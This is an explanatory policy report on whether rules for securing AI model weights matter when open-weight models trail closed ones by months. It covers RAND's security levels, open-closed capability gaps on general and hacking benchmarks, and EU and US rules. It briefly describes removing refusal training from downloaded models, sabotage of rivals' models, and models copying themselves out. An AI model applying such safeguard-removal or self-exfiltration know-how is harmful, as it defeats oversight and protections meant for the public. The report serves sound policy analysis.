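# Do national rules on securing AI model weights matter when rivals publish theirs?

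## What would a weight-security rule protect, and why might open models defeat it?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly runs text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with the finished file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

A weight-security mandate legally requires a developer to protect its model's weights against stated kinds of attacker. Governments are considering such requirements and already impose some of them. But developers in China and elsewhere publish their own models' weights for anyone to download, and critics ask why a country should pay to protect one model's weights when similar ones are free.

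### What a copy gives its holder

Leading AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimate of under half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Training costs have since risen to hundreds of millions of dollars for each leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone who steals a model's weights avoids paying for both the training and the research that preceded it. To run the model, the thief needs only the weights, hardware and a description of how the model's parts fit together, which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda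 for the field, warns that a rival state could use such a theft to erase what may be years of technological advantage. However, the stolen weights would not give the rival the team that made the model or the next model.

RAND also singled out weights for a practical reason. The file is so big that a defender has a fair chance of noticing someone copying it, and few people need to read all of it. A developer can keep it on a few guarded machines, behind software that returns only the model's answers.

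Research ideas are harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques spread across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, any of which can leak in a conversation. Such leaks matter too, because better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. A rule about weights protects these techniques only to the extent that stolen weights can reveal some of them.

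### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model's developer keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model. Customers may use it through a chat window or a programming interface, or even train it further on their own data, but the weights stay on machines the developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. "Open source" is usually the wrong name for it, since most publishers of weights withhold the training code and data.

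The developer of a closed model can monitor every request. For example, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, then banned and reported them. When someone runs a model on their own computer, nobody else can monitor their requests this way.

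The operator of a closed model can also withdraw or repair it for every user at once. A publisher of weights can ask hosting sites to take the file down. This stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone determined enough will find a copy that somebody saved or reposted.

A model's safeguards are the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests and the filters that check its inputs and outputs. A downloaded model comes without the filters that run on the developer's servers. It still has the refusal training, but a user can undo that with a modest set of harmful examples or remove the refusals by editing the weights directly. Researchers have had more success leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also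 lose some useful knowledge.

Open models also have security benefits. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the guardrails on the advanced closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

A stolen closed model is roughly like an open one, except that only the thief has it. It may even be worse than an open model of equal ability, because a developer who never meant to publish may have relied on server-side filters and monitoring, which the stolen copy lacks.

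Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one leading model, arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

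### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well to guard weights uses the scale in RAND's 2024 report. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts which attackers could manage each. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
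|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; an ordinary cloud provider's security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, insiders, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | Interfaces that make copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
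| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, of a kind the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, a handful in all | A fully isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers |

The definitions are weaker than the table may suggest. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while at SL5 one need only be able to plausibly claim that it can. The experts agreed closely on the two lowest levels and hardly at all on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an operation that a top state had made a priority. A legislator who writes SL5 into law is therefore requiring protection whose value specialists dispute.

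The upper levels have at least become more feasible. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a draft standard for it, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities can be built today with proven technology, provided they only run finished models. Such a site would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. SL3 is far more ordinary, and RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it into 262 controls that a developer could put in place step by step within six to twelve months.

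In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. She co-leads a task force that works to make SL5 available to American developers, but said the estimate was her own. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by an outside analyst, rated the frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It also credited Anthropic with a few SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. In December 2026 EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed a Financial Times account of security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five.

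If that scale is RAND's, the two 2026 judgements agree that the leading developers can probably keep out criminals but cannot count on keeping out states. A mandate set at SL3 would then mostly constrain developers with weaker security. A mandate set at SL4 or SL5 would change what the leaders do, and RAND expects serious sacrifices of productivity and convenience at those levels.

### The argument that it is futile

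Even RAND grants that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it has no value. The futility argument stretches that point from copies to substitutes:

1. Models nearly as good as the best closed ones are free to download.
2. Someone who steals a closed model therefore gains little over someone who downloads an open one.
3. Securing weights is costly, in money and in the speed of research.
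4. So a mandate in one country, which cannot stop developers elsewhere from publishing, buys little for what it costs.

Alec Muffett's *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* replies directly to RAND, which had written that protecting frontier models would become more important as they grew more capable. Muffett, who started with Unix in the 1980s, thinks it will become less important, and says he has seen the same cycle with the Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films.

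Muffett's longest example is Unix. AT&T owned the operating system and let universities have the source code under severe legal restrictions, which they largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied the code and hoarded it. This lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, which was free and open to inspection, became a credible replacement and most proprietary versions of Unix died out or retreated into niches. Muffett thinks AI is repeating this faster. Less than two years passed between news of the first big leak of a company's model and news of hobbyists running a 671-billion-parameter model on a $1,500 PC. He doesn't object to RAND's security measures in themselves, and would use them to protect a corporate strategy document or a staff database. But he argues that a company or country that relies on secrecy and regulation to keep its lead will lose to one that gives its work away and keeps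 advancing.

In this account, Unix code leaked because AT&T had given it to universities full of people who wanted to read it, whereas the developer of a closed model needn't give the weights to anyone. Outsiders also wrote a substitute for Unix, which supports the first premise, but that took about twenty years, and the licensed code was still worth guarding in the meantime. The analogy is therefore good evidence that a technical secret can lose its value, but much weaker evidence that model weights already have.

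Some people who favour security support the third premise. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. Of the four approaches they compare, government-enforced standards give the most protection but put the heaviest burden on industry. But the bodies behind the seven regimes acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

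### The case for security anyway

Defenders of a mandate mostly dispute the second premise. Open-weight models may trail closed ones by months, but those months can matter, because during them a stolen model can do things that no downloadable model can. How much this exposure period matters depends on what the extra ability lets someone do.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also objects that the comparison leaves out the closed models that matter most. It argues that the most capable and dangerous ones are probably those that companies run in-house, including versions without any safeguards, and that a thief inside the network wouldn't take only the models on sale.

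Finally, a state may want things it can't get by downloading a published model. Thiergart considered what security would be for if China caught up and published its models, and her main answer was sabotage. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, each side has a reason to damage the other's models or training data, perhaps so subtly that the victim notices only that it is falling behind. She added that other states with strong hackers would still have their own reasons to attack. This answer also broadens the argument, since protecting a model from tampering is a different task from keeping it secret, even where the same security measures do both.

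### Criminals, terrorist groups and rival states

RAND's scale sorts attackers by capability, but the dispute over whether securing weights is futile is about their goals. Whether a thief "gains little" from stolen weights depends on what the thief wants them for.

Criminals, whether lone hackers or syndicates, want money. SL2 and SL3 are the security levels meant for these attackers. For them, using a free model is a serious alternative to stealing one, because a fraudster needs only a model good enough to make money.

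A terrorist group wants to do great harm, perhaps only once. RAND groups well-resourced terrorists with crime syndicates, so SL3 is again the level that should stop them. A model's average lead over open models is a poor guide to how much its stolen weights would help such a group. Even a small lead could be decisive if one crucial step in making a weapon lies just beyond what open models can help with, but a large lead might not matter if there is no such step.

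Insiders can work for any of these attackers. RAND classes a disgruntled employee as an SL3 threat, but the same employee paid by a foreign intelligence service requires SL4 or SL5 defences.

A rival state has the widest range of aims. It may want to use the model, learn how it was built, save its own developers time, or do damage. The value of stolen weights depends a good deal on which state takes them. China is home to developers of leading open-weight models, so its agencies have less use for a model about as good as those, and perhaps more use for a competitor's methods or unreleased work. A state with no leading developer can download the Chinese models. To get anything better, it has to buy access to a stronger model, train its own model on the stronger one's answers, or steal the weights.

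## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because researchers test different abilities and calculate the lag differently.

### Counting the months

To measure the lag, researchers usually take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the date when a closed model first scored as high, and count the days from then until the open model's weights were released.

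When the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model trailed closed ones by about two months, by one measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

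By 3 December Raschka's figure for the same two models had risen to 93 days, because he was counting from a later date and nobody had published a better open model. This measure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops. A researcher who measures only on release days will therefore report a smaller gap than one who averages over a year. Neither figure gives the distance to the newest closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368 by then, and nobody will know how long open models need to reach that level until one does.

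The measured gap also depends on which closed model the open one is compared with. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model usually scores between two of them. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a gap of five months, although Kimi K2.6 hadn't caught up with that model. Counting from GPT-5, which it had passed, gives more than eight months.

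The longer count is more relevant to weight security. By these scores, someone who stole GPT-5 on launch day would have had it for more than eight months before Kimi K2.6 overtook it. The scores are imprecise, though. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes both closed models' scores.

The exposure period starts with the theft, so a thief who steals the weights months after release gains less. Reaching SL3 can take up to a year, so a developer that starts only when a model is finished could leave it poorly protected for most of the period that matters.

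### General ability

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. The average difference in score was about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Epoch repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

For the second estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated every model's score. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these redraws. This rule is generous because an open model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of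 the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew from four months to six.

Epoch also gives two reasons why its figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. The index leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

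In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek had reported results about level with those of closed models that were two months old, but CAISI found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. One of these was PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. But V4 Pro slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on all three public mathematics tests, so someone who saw only those results would have concluded that the gap had closed.

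To combine such results, CAISI borrows a statistical model from the marking of exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the answers, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro therefore means about fourteen times the odds, a bigger difference than "eight months behind" might suggest.

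In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a smaller gap for a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about six months behind, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

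CAISI and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours both compare American models with Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. This is nearly the same as comparing open models with closed ones, because the strongest open models have recently been Chinese. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model on 3 December, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Chinese developers also keep some models closed, so the national gap could be smaller than the gap between open and closed models.

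All these figures concern the largest open models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. An August 2025 summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts models that fit on a consumer graphics card up to a year behind the frontier. So an amateur with one computer is further behind than these figures suggest, but would have the same trouble running a stolen closed model.

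### Hacking ability

An average over many subjects can hide the size of the gap in the abilities that worry governments most, such as hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured hacking separately since 2023. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

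AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, from novice to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. One such test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. So on this test V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind the leading closed models, which is outside AISI's headline range.

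AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may just fail to follow a long plan. If planning is the problem, an attacker who can take over at the difficult step would get more use from the open model than its score suggests.

The open models are cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. The price of one try with Opus 4.5 would buy more than 40 with V4-Pro. Extra tries help when failure has no consequences, as in searching a program for flaws, but much less when the first failed attempt alerts the victim. These are advertised prices, and a thief running stolen weights would pay only for the computing.

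AISI says these results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities, so they don't show how far open models trail closed ones in biology, for instance. It also declined to predict whether open models would make a jump similar to the one it saw in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability since its testing began.

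Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, was an early test of that. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. But on Raschka's general index, K3 trailed closed models by 95 days when its weights came out.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models achieved that for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2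 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in August. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found it strong at building complete attacks without human help. Their report came about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which they call the first model able to build sophisticated attacks of this kind. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress what open ones can do. Epoch's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 slightly further behind. But neither result suggests that the April jump gave closed models a years-long lead.

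### Why one model can have several gaps

GLM-5.2 has more published comparisons than most open models, and its lag behind closed models is twice as long on the least favourable test as on the most favourable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, using Artificial Analysis's general index.

| What the test covers | Closed model with a similar result | Approximate gap |
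|---|---|---|
| General index, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| All fields together, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The two government institutes find similar gaps on hacking benchmarks, so the four-month figure is unlikely to be a quirk of one laboratory's set-up. The gap is longer on the long simulated attack, where a model has to keep a plan going, than on short tasks. CAISI's overall estimate of the gap is also longer than the general index's, although both cover several fields.

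Tuning to public tests may explain part of that last difference. Developers can train on public questions, or very similar ones, which raises a model's score more than its ability. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis later rebuilt its main index so that developers could not train on most of it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the revised index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which also says that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. But one of those tests measures how often a model makes things up, so the change could also reflect a real weakness that the old index missed.

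A general capability index is a reasonable guide to whether a business would accept an open model as a substitute. But a lawmaker worried about hacking or weapons needs to know how far open models trail in those specific abilities, measured on tests the developers haven't seen. Even for hacking, only some of those figures exist.

### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

AISI's figures suggest that open models are catching up, while Epoch's suggest that they have slipped back a little. Both can be right, since AISI's figures concern hacking and Epoch's concern general ability. But Epoch's change is also too small to be strong evidence, because the 90% confidence interval for the 2026 gap runs from 7 to 11 points and the earlier gap was about 7. Epoch also compared five months with an average over nearly three years, during which the gap varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models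 growing?*, by the makers of a coding benchmark, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived only four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

Extending a trend line hasn't predicted the gap well. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (June 2026) noted that the gap on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December. He doubted the prediction because when he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average gap stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index and found open models 93 days behind.

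A falling gap in test scores may also not reflect a change in what open models are useful for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement at its release. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If they are right, open models became a serious alternative for paying customers only in 2026, even though they had trailed closed models by about as few months before.

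The main reason to expect the gap to close is that catching up can take fewer resources than leading. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain to post-training, the further training a model gets after its long first run on general text. A developer that can improve a model this much without repeating the first run can release new versions quickly. Chinese developers can also train on the answers of stronger American models. 80,000 Hours reports that, based on computing power alone, they would be about 13 months behind, about twice the gap it finds.

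The same comparison gives a reason to expect the gap to widen, because an advantage that depends on copying and on rented American chips can disappear if developers lose access to either. Tom's Hardware forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as American rules on renting chips tighten and closed developers get better at blocking copying. It cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of chips. These are only early signs.

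AI-assisted research could have a larger effect. A developer with the best model can use it to help build the next one, months before anyone outside has a model as good. Followers get similar help once open models reach that level, so the developer's lead grows only if each new generation speeds up research by more than the last. None of the measurements so far separates this effect from the others.

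Faster progress would also make a gap of the same number of months represent a larger difference in capability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a comparison by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours the tasks take human experts. Lyptus put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Since 2024, task length had also doubled about every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks roughly half as long as closed models could. At the average pace since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, the same gap would have meant tasks about two-thirds as long. A stolen closed model can therefore become more valuable to a hacker even if the gap in months stays the same.

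## What do existing rules require, and how do they treat open models?

Some rules stop applying to a closed model once an open one surpasses it, so the length of the gap between closed and open models has legal consequences. There are at least two such rules, one in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and one in a January 2025 US export rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce. They measure the best open model differently, so a closed model can fall under one rule but not the other.

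### The EU duty and its exemption

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market, to give each model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

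The Act doesn't define "adequate". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted, provides the detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply and show this in some other way.

In Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories promise to protect a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The promise covers development as well as use, and lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Each developer defines its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers its security measures should stop. Those attackers must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others the developer should expect.

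The Code doesn't set a level on RAND's scale. A developer only has to explain, in a report to the Commission's AI Office, how far its measures match international standards or guidance such as RAND's. One signatory might therefore aim for SL3 and another for SL4, and the AI Office would have to judge whether each was adequate.

An appendix lists the measures developers are expected to take. They should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only in temporary memory. They should limit how fast data can leave through any interface to the weights, and check at least every six months who has access. They should also run background checks on staff who could reach the weights, and isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out. Several of these resemble RAND's SL3 measures. A developer can replace a listed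 measure with another that achieves the same objective.

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. It still applies if the best open model is only equally capable.

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities count for the exemption. GLM-5.2 was further behind on a simulated network attack than on narrow hacking tasks, so a closed model could be worse than an open one on the narrow tasks and still better at the full attack. The Code also doesn't specify a test for the exemption or a procedure for claiming it. Presumably the developer first decides whether its model qualifies, and the AI Office can disagree.

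Another part of the Code sets a stricter test for a similar comparison. Before a developer can treat a new model as no riskier than an older one, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability in question. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error. Signatories also agree to interpret every commitment in light of the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk. On that principle, a closed model that is still the best at hacking shouldn't lose its protection because an open one beats it at mathematics. This is the more sensible reading, but a developer could argue for a looser one.

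The exemption applies only to the security commitment. The developer still has to assess the model's risks, send reports on it to the AI Office and disclose serious incidents. If someone steals the weights, for example, the developer has five days after learning of the theft to send a first report.

The AI Act contains no such exemption, and Article 55 still requires adequate protection. In effect, the Code treats a model as adequately protected without any particular safeguards once an open model has overtaken it. A developer that hasn't signed the Code would have to persuade the Commission to accept the same argument.

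The Code's security duty ends on the day a developer publishes its model's weights. But the Code also restricts open models through its rules on risk. A signatory can put a model on the market only after finding that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and one of the safety measures the Code suggests is to hold back the weights at first.

The exemption may matter more as training compute grows. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 line within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the line or use other criteria. If the Commission leaves it unchanged, the exemption will spare signatories from having to secure the many models that pass the line but are less capable than a freely downloadable model.

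### The American export threshold

The American rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, treated model weights as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Along with limits on chip sales, it created a new export class, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. As The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains, exporting such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally approve exports to 19 places, the United States and 18 close partners, and refuse all others.

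BIS counted operations across the whole of training, including later fine-tuning. Its worked example, for a simple network, uses six operations for each weight and each piece of training data:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data. Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion word fragments would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Many large models use only some of their weights for each fragment, which lowers the number of operations.

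The count could also include another model's training. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a large closed one could therefore count as a large model, while one distilled from an open model would not.

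Published weights were exempt because American export rules don't cover published technology. The exemption also covered published models that someone had trained further, unless the extra training was very large. A developer could therefore post its weights online without a licence, even if it needed one to send them to an Indian company.

The 10^26 line could also rise. BIS excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model, using the most efficient published methods. To match it meant to be as capable according to a combination of widely used benchmarks. The threshold was therefore the larger of two numbers:

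threshold = max(10^26, operations needed to match the best published model by published methods)

The second number can differ a lot from the open model's own training compute, because the open model's developer may have used a wasteful method, or an efficient one that it kept secret. BIS also specified that the number should not fall as methods improved, so a better algorithm couldn't bring a model back under the controls.

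To find out how the rules applied to them, developers could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling. This would have given them more certainty than the EU exemption does, provided the agencies kept their guidance up to date.

The rule required some security, though mainly for weights abroad. According to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, companies based in the 19 listed places could keep weights in most other countries without a licence if the facility met certain conditions. The facility had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet its staff, and monitor and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. Any interface through which someone could extract the weights within six months had to be narrow and thoroughly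 reviewed by the operator. But the rule put no general duty on American developers to secure weights that stayed in the United States.

Developers never had to comply with any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave them 120 days from publication to meet most of the rule and a year to meet the main security conditions. In May 2025, just before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. AGORA lists the rule as defunct, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq, describes a policy of non-enforcement. The rule is unenforced either way, but its text remains the most detailed attempt to tie a control on closed weights to the progress of open ones.

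### One closed model under both rules

Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Another developer then releases a slightly better model for download, trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations, and publishes the method it used. Because the closed model is now inferior to a downloadable one, Commitment 6 no longer requires its developer to protect it. The American threshold, however, would have stayed at 10^26, because anyone could match the open model with only 3 × 10^25 operations. The closed model would therefore have remained under export control.

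The table shows how the result changes if the open model is better or worse, or if its developer keeps the method secret. The numbers are invented.

| Best open model, compared with the closed one | Operations to match the open model by published methods | EU Code | US export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, efficient method published | 3 × 10^25 | Exempt | Controlled |
| Slightly better, efficient method kept secret | 4 × 10^26 | Exempt | Not controlled |
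| Equal, efficient method published | 3 × 10^25 | Must protect | Controlled |
| Slightly worse, only wasteful methods published | 4 × 10^26 | Must protect | Not controlled |

In the top row, the American rule would have restricted the weights of a model less capable than one anyone could download for free. The rule was based on the amount of computation used in training, and 3 × 10^26 operations is a lot, even if another developer has since found a way to use less.

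The bottom row shows the opposite mistake. The closed model is better than any downloadable model because its developer has more efficient methods than the published ones. Those methods also keep its training compute below the threshold, so the rule would not have covered it. Developers with the best secret techniques would have been the most likely to be exempt, even though thieves would probably most want to steal from them.

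The EU Code handles both of these cases correctly because it compares what the models can do. But it relies on capability measurements, which are less certain than a count of operations. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, an open model, included the scores of two closed models, so nobody can say with confidence which model is inferior.

### When the EU duty might lapse

AISI's comparisons give a rough idea of how long Commitment 6 might protect a model released in February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5.2 roughly matched those two models on narrow hacking tasks in June, four months after their release. A tie isn't enough to end the duty, so if the AI Office looked only at hacking, the duty would probably have continued past June, but perhaps not for long.

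On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model almost seven months older. With the same lag, an open model would have caught up with the February models in about September. In CAISI's overall comparison, GLM-5.2 was six months behind, which suggests August.

The duty could therefore have lapsed at any time from summer to autumn 2026, depending on the test. On the earliest estimate, it lapsed before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so the Commission could not have fined anyone for failing to protect a February model after that date.

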